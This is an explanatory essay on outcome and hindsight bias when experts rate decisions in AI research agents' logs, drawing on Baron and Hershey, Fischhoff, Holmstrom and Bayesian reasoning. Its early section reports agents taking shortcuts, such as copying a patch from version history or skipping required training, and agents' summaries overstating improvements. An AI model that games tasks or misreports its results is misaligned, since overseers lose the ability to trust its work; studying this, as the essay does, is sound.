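# Outcome bias and hindsight when experts judge research decisions from AI agent logs

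## What is judged when an expert reads a research agent's log

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision higher after a good outcome than after a bad one, by more than the outcome justifies as evidence. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, because one now knows it. Psychologists have documented both in people who assess medical decisions, gambles and cases of negligence. The same problem now arises when experts read the log of a research project that an AI system ran by itself and rate the choices it made, because they usually know whether the project succeeded.

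### Research agents and their logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and acts towards goals in a complex environment with little human input. A research agent is an AI agent that plans experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. It consists of a language model, which does the reasoning, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and passes results back to it. At each step the model writes some reasoning and usually a command, the computer returns an output or an error message, and the model reads that before taking the next step. A run can last from a handful of steps to several thousand.

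The log is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, reasoned, did and observed in one run. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, write each step as $s_t = (a_t, o_t, m_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the observation it returned and $m_t$ the agent's reasoning notes. Human research leaves a less complete record. A published paper shows the path that worked, as Shi and colleagues point out, and even a careful lab notebook includes only part of the reasoning. Agents' logs have gaps too, because some models' records omit the reasoning and a reviewer has to infer it from the actions. Kirgis and colleagues also count as part of the log everything the agent started with, such as its instructions and tools, and everything at the end, including the grader's decision. A reviewer who opens a full log to assess a choice made on the second day will therefore find the grader's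 decision on the whole run in the same file.

Experts read the log because a run's score doesn't show how the agent achieved it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes final outcomes as only a coarse indication of performance. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that "fixed" a software bug by copying the patch from the project's version history. Shi and colleagues cite an agent that had to predict how a model's performance would change with more computing power. The point of the task was to train models at different scales, but the agent produced its prediction without doing so. The agents' own summaries are a poor substitute for the log. When Shi and colleagues compared claims with logged results in 119 runs, only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real.

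A bad score also doesn't show whether an agent spent hours without progress methodically eliminating dead ends or trying things aimlessly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses a model judge, which is a language model asked to rate a run, a decision or a piece of research. The paper instructs the judge not to treat a reward of zero as a sign of poor work by default, because the infrastructure may have been down.

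### An agent with 20 GPU-hours left

In an invented example, an agent has to make a small language model train faster. It has a promising hypothesis that the model would learn more quickly if it saw easy texts before hard ones. The agent tests this once, on a very small model with a single random starting point, and finds no difference between sorted and shuffled texts. It now has 20 GPU-hours left (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). A proper test, on a larger model and with several repetitions, would use nearly all of them. So would a safer experiment, tuning the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Such tuning often brings a modest gain. The agent notes that sorting the texts "has no effect", drops the hypothesis and uses the remaining GPU-hours to tune the learning rate.

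The story has two endings. In the successful one, the tuning cuts training time by a tenth and the agent reports a positive result. In the other, the tuning brings no improvement, the budget is spent and the agent has no result to report. The two logs are identical up to the choice. Neither contains any evidence of what sorted texts would have done for a larger model, since the agent never ran that test.

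The pattern is realistic. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which agents rejected reasonable hypotheses after tests too small to settle them.

A decision point is a step in the log where the agent chose one course of action when others were open, such as the step where the invented agent drops its hypothesis. The outcome is what followed from the decision. In this example it is whether the tuning produced a gain, and in other cases it may be a rejected paper.

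### Result, execution and decision

A reviewer of this log could be rating any of three things. The first is the result, which is either a tenth off the training time or no saving. The second is the execution, meaning whether the agent wrote the tuning code correctly, ran it without errors and compared it with a fair baseline. The third is the agent's decision to give up on sorted texts after one small test.

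The quality of a decision can easily differ from the quality of its execution. If a run failed because of a bug in the tuning code, the execution was poor, but the bug has no bearing on whether the agent should have dropped its hypothesis two days earlier. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Tasteful Agent* that the outcome of a single run does not directly show whether a judgement in it was good, because execution quality and the environment also determine the outcome. In medicine, one can at least imagine one person making the decision and another carrying it out. In one experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants that the physician who decided on a procedure never performed it. A research agent does both, and a disappointing result may be due to a bad decision, poor execution, or neither.

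Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the agent knew or could have found out at the time. Pan and colleagues formalize this for a choice between two directions. Let $h_t$ be the log up to the choice, $c$ one of the directions and $U$ a measure of the outcome. The better direction has the higher expected outcome, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h_t, c]$. The actual outcome is a single draw from the range of outcomes that this expectation averages over, so a good choice can still turn out badly.

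The formula covers only what was already in the log, but "could have found out" also includes information the agent could have obtained. Before dropping its hypothesis, the invented agent could have calculated how large an effect a single run on a tiny model could detect, which takes no GPU time. If that calculation would have shown that the test was nearly uninformative, skipping it counts against the decision equally in both endings. In the agent's favor, its budget was finite and a modest gain was within reach. Competent reviewers might disagree about the choice, but any reviewer who rates it differently in the two endings needs a reason.

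Learning the outcome can give a reviewer good reason to change their rating of a decision. For instance, a failure may lead a reviewer to notice a flaw in the plan that the agent could have seen. The warranted outcome effect is the part of the change in rating that is justified because the outcome is evidence about the decision. Outcome bias is any change beyond that.

Scoring a decision separately from its result is hard, even for evaluations designed to do it. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and scored each run on three dimensions: what the agent chose to pursue, whether it turned that choice into a working result (execution), and how it used feedback. The separate scores were useful in one respect, because they showed different strengths behind similar final scores. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro had final scores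 of 0.663 and 0.652, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 to 0.889) and lower on use of feedback (0.858 to 0.920).

The two models tied at 0.555 on choice of direction. Li and colleagues compute this number from the best task score the run had reached by its early, middle and late stages, so it is not a rating of judgement. The measure is objective and reproducible, as they intended, but it rewards directions that turned out well. In the example, the agent would score higher for the same choice in the successful ending than in the failed one.

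### What the agent had already seen

The example contains two kinds of result, and a reviewer has to treat them differently. The null result of the small test is an intermediate result, which the agent had read and was reacting to when it made the choice. The gain or lack of gain from the tuning is the final outcome, which the agent could not have known at that point. A reviewer who tried to be fair by ignoring every result in the log would also ignore the null test, and would then be assessing a different choice from the one the agent faced.

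Shi and colleagues base their scoring on the same distinction. They require the agent's stated beliefs at every step $t$ to be faithful to the evidence returned up to that step, and they never use the task's outcome score. They count each belief only from the step where its exact wording first appears, which guards against an agent claiming afterwards that it expected a surprising result. If the invented agent wrote in its final report that it had always doubted the value of sorted texts, that sentence would not be evidence that it had doubts when it made the choice.

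A long log has many decision points, and the same observation can be fair evidence for judging one decision and hindsight for judging another. Suppose the numbers look flat five hours into the tuning, and the agent carries on. The flat numbers are fair evidence for judging the choice to continue, because they are an intermediate result the agent ought to have weighed. But they came after the agent chose to drop the hypothesis, so using them to judge that earlier choice would be hindsight.

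Baron and Hershey distinguish Actor Information, which only the decision maker knows, from Judge Information, which only the person who later evaluates the decision knows, and Joint Information, which both know. A good log turns much of the agent's Actor Information into Joint Information, an advantage that people who review human decisions seldom have. The final outcome remains Judge Information however detailed the log is.

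### Two biases, two routes

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse because both begin with knowledge of the outcome. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes them by what the experimenter measures. Hindsight bias is a change in the estimated likelihood of an outcome, and outcome bias is a change in the perceived quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey describe two ways the outcome can affect a reviewer's rating of a decision. It can change how probable the reviewer thinks the outcome was, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly.

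In an example with made-up numbers, a reviewer of the invented log learns from a reliable source that tuning the learning rate brings a gain in six out of ten such projects. She also learns the odds and likely size of a gain from sorted texts, so she has nothing left to guess about the agent's bet. If she still rates the choice 7 out of 10 after a success and 4 after a failure, hindsight about the odds cannot explain the gap, because she was told the odds. The gap is outcome bias alone. Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even when they told participants the probabilities.

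If the reviewer isn't told the odds, she has to estimate them, and the outcome can affect her estimate. She might give the tuning a 30% chance of success after seeing it fail, but 80% if she had seen it succeed. Even if she consistently rates decisions only by their odds, her ratings will differ because she estimated different odds in each case. Some revision can be legitimate, since one failure is slight evidence that such experiments fail. Hindsight bias is the revision beyond what the evidence supports, which makes her overstate how clearly the agent could have foreseen the outcome.

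In the classic demonstration of this distortion, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff found that people who were told that an outcome had occurred judged it more likely. In a later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of the actual outcome at about 61% under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions. Kneer and Skoczeń found in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, across ten experiments with 2,043 participants, that harmful outcomes raised the perceived probability of harm, which in turn increased the negligence that participants attributed.

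Hindsight bias can push different judgements in opposite directions, though. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured three components of it. Participants' memory of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome they had learned, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. A reviewer may misremember what she expected from a run without deciding that the agent should have expected the result.

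Giving the reviewer reliable odds would block only the first of the two routes. Withholding the outcome from her would block both, provided she cannot guess it.

### Masking and truncation

One of the two ways to keep the outcome from the reviewer is masking, which removes the final outcome from the log she reads. In the example, she would see the null test, the choice, the tuning code and the 20 hours running down, but not whether training became faster. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar in their work on log analysis, giving model judges an agent's full log, its submission and the reference answer, but not the grade. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) also studies scores from model judges that do not see how the run ended.

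Truncating the log at the decision point hides everything that came later from the reviewer. She reads the null result, the remaining budget and the agent's stated reasons for dropping the hypothesis. Pan and colleagues cut the log slightly earlier, just before the choice, and ask a model which of two directions to take.

In the example, the logs of the success and the failure are identical up to the choice, so if both are cut there, no reviewer can rate them differently because of how the run ended. Masking only the final result leaves the agent's notes from the tuning experiment in both logs, and a remark about flat numbers in hour five may reveal the outcome. Truncation removes those notes, but they are also the reviewer's only evidence of how well the agent carried out the tuning.

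## When an outcome is evidence about the decision

A reviewer loses nothing by not seeing the outcome if it holds no evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey argue that it holds none when the reviewer already has all the information the decision maker had. They reason that a fact that emerges after a decision could not have improved it, and so has no direct bearing on its quality. They quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" and wanted people to evaluate it by the stakes and the odds.

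The invented agent that dropped its hypothesis about sorted texts had 20 GPU-hours at stake, and the odds were the chances of a gain from tuning and from a proper test of the hypothesis. A reviewer who knows the stakes and the odds can judge the decision before reaching the end of the log. If she then raises her rating because the tuning cut training time by a tenth, she is crediting the agent for luck.

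Reviewers seldom know all of this, though, and Baron and Hershey do not claim that outcomes are irrelevant to someone who knows less.

### What a reviewer can learn from an outcome

A reviewer who doesn't know what odds the decision maker was working with can reasonably infer something about those odds from the outcome. In the extreme case, Baron and Hershey write, someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably guess at first that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. They add that no one can infer from an outcome how much the decision maker valued each possible result. A reviewer therefore has to check the research agent's instructions to learn whether they ranked a safe small gain above a long shot.

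This kind of inference can be hard to distinguish from bias. Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down. Learning whether the patient had fallen out of bed changed how probable the participants thought a fall had been. This may have been hindsight bias, but a fall was also evidence about the patient, who may have been drowsy or restless in a way the nurse could have seen.

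Outcomes can also teach a reviewer about the odds in similar cases if she doesn't already know them. Each card drawn from a deck of unknown composition is evidence about the proportion of red cards, but drawing with replacement from a deck she knows to be ordinary teaches her nothing. A reviewer who has read forty logs in which tuning the learning rate brought no gain should expect less from the forty-first attempt. She should fault an agent for trying it only if the agent could have known this too.

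Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that even people who have all the evidence can use the outcome. His example is a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway, given the evidence available at the time. Her estimate is higher if she knows that a train did derail. Hedden considers the higher estimate generally permissible and sometimes required, because the juror cannot be certain that she has weighed the evidence correctly, even if she has. The derailment is a reason to think that if she made a mistake, she put the probability too low.

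The argument applies to a reviewer who has the whole log but isn't sure what it supports. It justifies only a limited shift in her estimate. Suppose she has no idea how likely the tuning was to help and considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Her estimate should start at 50% and move to 67% after a success or 33% after a failure. Most reviewers know more than that and should move less. The reviewer in the earlier example put the chance at 80% after a success and 30% after a failure, a wider gap than even this much ignorance would justify.

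*Only fools avoid hindsight bias* similarly argues that someone who is unsure how likely she had thought an event was has reason to raise her estimate of that earlier expectation when she learns that the event happened. A reviewer who says after a success that she had more or less expected it may therefore be partly justified.

Psychologists also disagreed about when such shifts count as a bias. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron criticized earlier research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes was a bias. Lipshitz objected, in a 1995 reply with the same main title, that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary version of this fallacy is to reason that because good decisions have good outcomes and this outcome was good, the decision was good.

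Part of that reasoning is valid when stated in terms of probabilities. If good decisions succeed more often than bad ones, a success makes it more probable that the decision was good. Whether the decision was probably good also depends on how probable that was before anyone knew the outcome. Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge decisions by their outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. That is true if they only want to describe what reviewers do, but anyone who wants to correct reviewers' ratings needs to know how much the outcome should change them.

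### How far the rating should move

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let $p$ be the probability, judged from the log alone, that the decision was sound. Let $a$ be the probability of a success if it was sound and $b$ the probability of a success if it was unsound. After a success, the reviewer's probability that the decision was sound should be

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

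and after a failure it should be

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)}.$$

Suppose that sound decisions succeed half the time ($a = 0.5$) and unsound ones 30% of the time ($b = 0.3$). A reviewer who finds the log inconclusive might put the probability that the decision was sound at $p = 0.6$. After a success she should raise it to $0.30/(0.30 + 0.12)$, or 0.71, and after a failure she should lower it to $0.30/(0.30 + 0.28)$, or 0.52. If the log had already made her confident, at $p = 0.95$, the same calculation gives 0.97 after a success and 0.93 after a failure.

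The gap between the two results is the warranted outcome effect, about 0.2 for the unsure reviewer and about 0.04 for the confident one. If they expressed these probabilities as ratings out of ten, the unsure reviewer could justify a difference of two points and the confident one less than half a point. The gap is just as small for a reviewer who is almost certain that the decision was bad, because the outcome adds little information when the log already makes clear whether the decision was good.

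The gap also disappears if $a$ and $b$ are equal. Suppose the reviewer knows that tuning brings a gain in six out of ten such projects, but can't decide whether a probable small gain was worth more than a possible large one. The tuning had a 60% chance of success whichever was worth more, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0.6 and the outcome shouldn't change her rating. A reviewer who is unsure about a decision therefore has reason to use its outcome only if the probability of that outcome depends on whether the decision was sound.

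These values of $a$ and $b$ are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If sound decisions succeeded 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the unsure reviewer's ratings should differ by nearly 0.6. In exploratory research the two rates are probably much closer, since sensible experiments often produce null results and poorly thought-out ones sometimes succeed by luck.

Whatever the values, a reviewer who marks agents down for failures but never marks them up for successes cannot be following the evidence, because the formula requires her possible final ratings, weighted by their probabilities, to average to her initial rating. In the first example, she should expect a success with probability 0.42 and a failure with probability 0.58, and the weighted average of her two possible final ratings is 0.6, the same as her initial rating. A reviewer who meets this requirement may still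 be biased, because she could overreact in both directions and get the right average.

### Holmstrom's condition for using a signal

Economists have studied a similar question about pay. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who sees the payoff $x$ from a worker's job but not the worker's effort $e$. Luck affects the payoff too, so paying by results alone makes the worker bear risks he cannot control. Holmstrom asks when both sides could gain by adding a further signal $y$, such as a supervisor's report, to the contract. The signal is useless exactly when the joint distribution of payoff and signal can be split into two factors,

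$$f(x, y; e) = g(x, y)\,h(x; e),$$

so that effort appears only in the factor without $y$. Once the employer knows the payoff in such a case, the signal is no more likely after hard work than after idleness. In every other case the signal has some value. This result is now known as the informativeness principle.

As Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb state the principle, a signal has value if and only if it affects a likelihood ratio. In the Bayesian formula, the corresponding ratio after a success is $a/b$. If $a/b$ equals 1, the success is not evidence about the decision.

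Applying this to research agents means swapping the two kinds of information, because the reviewer already has the log and the outcome is the extra signal. She should use the outcome only if it adds something about the decision that the log doesn't show. The principle is then compatible with both sides of the dispute. A reviewer should give the outcome no weight if she has complete information, but some weight if the log is incomplete, since in Holmstrom's model even a very noisy signal is worth having if it costs nothing. The result doesn't establish how much the signal is worth.

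In one of Holmstrom's examples, extra detail can change what an outcome means. A repairman's effort affects how long a machine keeps running, but a component outside his control can also break. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was the one he could not control. A log that traces a failure to a bug in the tuning code gives the same sort of detail.

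The case for showing a reviewer the outcome is weaker than in Holmstrom's model, because the employer in the model gives every signal exactly the right weight. A reviewer who overreacts to outcomes may rate decisions more accurately if she doesn't see an outcome that is only weakly informative.

The model also concerns rewards that the employer fixes in advance. Holmstrom acknowledges in a footnote that the employer can already work out from the contract how much effort a rational worker will make. When the employer pays less after a bad result, he is keeping to a scheme that gave the worker a reason to try, not discovering that the worker was idle. Baron and Hershey likewise accept that harsher punishment for worse consequences may set clearer precedents, even when everyone knows what the actor knew. So people may have good reasons to reward success even when they have no reason to think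 the decision behind it was better.

### What an agent's log leaves open

A reviewer with a complete log and expert knowledge of the field would come close to meeting the condition under which Baron and Hershey consider outcomes irrelevant. In practice, logs can be incomplete and reviewers can lack some of that knowledge.

Some logs omit the agent's reasoning. If the invented agent's log contained only commands and outputs, the reviewer could not see whether the agent had compared the likely gains from its two options or had chosen tuning out of habit. Even a log with full reasoning may leave out something the agent relied on. The underlying model might have learned in training that tuning usually helps in projects like this one, without the agent writing that down. That knowledge would be Actor Information, and a successful result would make it slightly more likely that the agent had it.

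If evaluators partly use outcomes to fill in missing information of this kind, outcomes should influence them less when they can see how a decision was made. In an experiment by Fisher et al. on bankruptcy predictions, knowing the outcome affected performance ratings less when evaluators could observe the decision process. The Bayesian formula predicts this reduction, but the experiment doesn't show that the remaining influence was legitimate.

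The reasoning in a log may also not be the real cause of the choice. The agent might write that the null test was its reason for tuning the learning rate when it would have done so whatever the test had shown. This matters if a reviewer is rating the quality of the agent's thinking, but not if she is rating the choice itself, because on the same evidence the tuning had the same expected result whatever led the agent to it.

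Baron and Hershey consider outcomes especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. But the outcome of one run is a poor test of whether an agent's stated reasons are genuine. In this situation, an agent that always tunes the learning rate would succeed just as often as one that chose tuning after careful thought. The reviewer would learn much more by changing the small test's result and seeing whether the agent makes the same choice.

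The reviewer may also know less about the field than the question requires. An expert on image recognition could follow every step in the log and still not know whether a null result on a very small language model carries over to larger ones. Hedden's argument applies to her because she has the evidence but is unsure what a competent specialist would have expected from it. A specialist reading the same log would learn less from the outcome. Both may be right to adjust their ratings, but by different amounts, so the warranted outcome effect depends on the reviewer as well as the log.

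Even the less expert reviewer can learn from the outcome only about the option the agent took. The result of the tuning may correct her view of how often tuning works, but to judge the agent's choice, she has to compare tuning with sorted texts, the option it didn't take.

Failures also make reviewers look harder for mistakes, such as the calculation the agent skipped before dropping its hypothesis. Baron and Hershey point out that an argument for gathering more information holds equally well after a good or bad outcome, although a bad outcome may make it more noticeable. A reviewer who searches only failed runs for such omissions will rate those runs lower than successful runs with the same flaws, even if every criticism she makes is correct.

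### Why a difference in ratings does not measure bias

Suppose one group of experts reads the invented log with the successful ending and rates the decision 7.1 out of 10 on average, while another group reads the failed version and rates it 5.2. If the log alone would have led both groups to put the probability that the decision was good at 0.6, the formula with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$ justifies the whole difference. If the log alone would have led them to 0.95, the same ratings differ by about five times too much. Identical ratings for the two endings would not prove good judgement, since experts who started at 0.6 would be ignoring evidence.

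*Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the difficulty outside the laboratory. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, the researchers asked 282 people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone and how good the International Olympic Committee's decision to choose London was. People who thought the Games were more successful tended to rate the decision more highly, with correlations of 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German one.

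Part of this may be reasonable. The questions included whether the committee had acted responsibly and considered all relevant information. Members of the public could hardly observe this, and successful Games are some evidence that the committee did both. General enthusiasm for the Olympics could also have raised both ratings. Blank and colleagues often use the neutral term "outcome effect" and consider the term "bias" justified only to the degree that people give the outcome too much weight.

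Researchers can isolate the undue part of an outcome's effect by designing an experiment in which the outcome should not affect the judgement at all. Baron and Hershey did this by telling participants the probabilities. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, made the effort of the people being judged perfectly observable and found that luck still biased the judgements. Baron and Hershey concede that participants in such experiments might not believe what they are told about the decision maker's information, but they count the resulting shift in judgement as a bias too, unless the participants have good reason for their disbelief.

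This design is harder to use with research agents' logs, because often nobody knows the true odds of a research decision. The alternative is to estimate the warranted outcome effect and subtract it. Researchers could ask experts who have not seen the outcome how likely it is that the decision was sound, and how often sound and unsound decisions of that kind succeed. They could then calculate how far the outcome should move ratings and compare this with the ratings of experts who know the outcome. If those ratings differed by three points and the calculation justified only two, the remaining point would be outcome bias. Errors in the experts' figures for $a$ and $b$ would distort this estimate.

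## Experiments with lay judges

Much of the evidence on outcome and hindsight bias comes from students and online volunteers who read short descriptions of other people's situations. The earliest experiments tested hindsight alone. Later ones gave participants the odds, so hindsight could not explain differences in their ratings.

### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

In Fischhoff's first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event that few of them would have known about. One account described the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of these groups were told a false outcome.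 Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

Among English-speaking students, those given no report of the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won put it at 57%. For a Gurka victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, for 24 comparisons in total. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and changed the odds most when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

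These shifts alone don't prove that the readers were biased. On average, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, which is about right for someone who knows nothing else about the case. A reader who considers every way of dividing 100% among four outcomes equally plausible should start at 25% for each and move to 40% for the one that happened, which doubles its odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Fischhoff's readers had some evidence and should probably have moved less, but he accepted that part of the change might reflect what they had learned from the outcome.

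The result of his second experiment is harder to excuse in this way. He gave 80 students the same accounts with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of readers who hadn't known it, which was not significantly different from the original 10.8 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. The guessers who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

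A reviewer who asks what a research agent should have foreseen has much the same task as Fischhoff's students. She knows how the tuning turned out and has to work out how it looked to an agent that didn't. The students made almost no allowance for their extra knowledge even when Fischhoff asked them to, so telling the reviewer to disregard the outcome probably won't be enough.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the readers considered relevant. Hebrew-speaking students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the statement that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses" at 5.78 on average, on a seven-point scale. Students who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11, and those given no outcome rated it 4.28. In the second experiment, readers thought they would have noticed the same patterns without knowing the outcome. In the invented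 log, the equivalent fact is how small the null test was. A reviewer who knows that the tuning failed may find this obvious and assume that the agent should have noticed it, while a reviewer of the successful run may overlook it.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, lists three of them in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the effect, with an average size of $d = 0.60$. Here $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect. However, the evidence for hindsight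 bias isn't limited to this design, since Kneer and Skoczeń also found that outcomes changed perceived probabilities in their ten experiments on negligence.

### Judging whether a result was predictable

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, tested for the same bias in judgments about scientific research. In three experiments, people judged how predictable the results of scientific studies were, and they tended to believe they had known all along what the studies would find. According to FORRT's entry for the 1977 paper, Chen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 608 participants and again found the bias, with an average $d$ of 0.40.

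This belief can lead people to criticize the researcher. Slovic and Fischhoff worried about observers who dismiss a study as unnecessary because its results seem obvious. A reviewer who knows that the invented agent's tuning brought no gain may feel that anyone could have predicted this, and fault the agent for using 20 GPU-hours on it. If the tuning had cut training time by a tenth, the same reviewer might have found that obvious too, and praised the agent's choice as sensible.

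The bias shrank when the researchers made people consider how a study could have turned out differently. A reviewer could copy this by writing down, before she rates the failed run, why the tuning might have worked. This would take a few minutes and would not require changing the log. She would probably still have some hindsight bias, because the exercise reduced the effect in the experiments but did not necessarily remove it.

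Outcomes can also change how people rate the research itself. In the thesis *Outcome Bias in Judgements of the Quality of Experimental Designs*, Bradon found that outcome information influenced ratings of experimental designs more than any other factor. Rating designs is close to what a log reviewer does. But a design's result may be evidence about its quality, so the strong influence is not necessarily unjustified.

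### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

Baron and Hershey tried to remove that ambiguity by telling participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew. Their participants were all undergraduates or members of a university class.

| Experiment | Participants | Decisions | What participants rated | Average gap between good and bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Surgery and medical tests | Decision, −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
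| 2 | 41 | Surgery and medical tests | Decision, −30 to 30 | 4.97 for surgery chosen by a physician, 4.15 for surgery chosen by a patient, 3.50 for tests |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | Decision, −30 to 30 | 9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | Surgery and medical tests | Decision, −30 to 30, and competence, 0 to 100 | 2.90 for the decision, 3.41 for competence |
| 5 | 111 | Choices between decks of cards | Willingness to let the person decide | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

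For ratings of the decision, the gap ranged from about 5% of the scale in Experiment 4 to about 17% in Experiment 3.

Experiment 1 included a case about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the quality of the physician's thinking at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The largest gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes in the experiment, 1.23 points, was for a physician's choice between two diagnostic tests that were equally good overall.

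Every participant in Experiment 1 rated both the successful and the failed version of each case, at separate points in the questionnaire. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and 46% of the paired ratings were identical. When the two ratings differed, the higher one went to the successful version about five times as often as to the failed one.

In Experiment 2, Baron and Hershey tested their suspicion that outcomes bias judges by drawing attention to the arguments they seem to confirm. A death on the operating table, for example, would make the risk of death seem more important. Participants rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision. Good outcomes made favorable arguments seem more important when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision concerned a test. All three kinds of decision showed outcome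 bias, so attention can explain only part of it.

Researchers are often criticized for skipping a check, and one of the testing cases is similar. A physician decided not to test a woman who had a 5% chance of cancer. Even a positive test would not have made cancer probable enough to treat at once, so the test was not worth its cost and danger. Participants still rated the decision −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer and −1.0 when she didn't.

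### The option not taken

In the medical cases, participants might have suspected that a physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility in Experiment 3 by having a fair roulette wheel determine the outcomes. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gap was largest in this experiment, so suspicions about what physicians knew cannot fully explain outcome bias.

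Some participants' ratings also depended on what the rejected option would have paid. When the man took the $200, he learned how the gamble would have ended. Participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing but 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across all such cases, the average gap was 5.03 points, about half the gap for outcomes that people actually received.

The man had $200 in both versions, so participants could not simply have been rewarding him for ending up with more money. They seem to have compared what he got with what he could have got. This fits regret theory, which Baron and Hershey cite. The theory explains people's choices by the regret or satisfaction they expect from such comparisons.

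A reviewer of the invented log cannot make such a comparison, because the agent never ran the larger test of sorted texts. But developers often run an agent many times on the same task, and another run may have tested the option this one rejected. If sorted texts halved the training time in that run, a reviewer who knows this may rate the choice of tuning lower, even though this agent had no access to that result. Preventing this would require keeping the reviewer unaware of what happened in the other runs, as well as the outcome of the run under review.

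### From one decision to the person who made it

Participants might have taken "bad decision" to mean only a decision that ended badly. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey therefore also asked participants to predict the physician's future competence, and to imagine that prospective patients would see the predictions when choosing a doctor. For each type of rating, they excluded participants who thought that outcomes should affect it. The physician never performed the procedure, so a death could not reflect poor surgical skill.

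The gaps were smaller but still significant. Participants who rated the decision lower after a failure also tended to rate the physician lower, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two biases. If reviewers of research agents do the same, one unlucky run could lower their opinion of both the decision and the agent.

Experiment 5 tested whether people would act on such opinions. Baron and Hershey asked students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of the two colors. Participants stated how much they would pay, or would need to receive, to let the student make two more choices. They answered once before learning anything about the student's decisions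 and again afterwards. Each participant saw only one outcome.

In two of the four versions, the student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A win with the mystery deck was a reason to stay with it, because a red card suggested that the deck contained many red cards, and a loss was a reason to switch. The losing student had therefore made the better second choice. Yet the outcome influenced participants more than this evidence about who had reasoned well. Of the 29 who saw the student win, 13 became more willing to hand over the decision and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

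### The 2023 replication

A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of an effect's size. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated only the heart case from Experiment 1, with 692 online participants. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed.

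| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size in 2023 | Effect size in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

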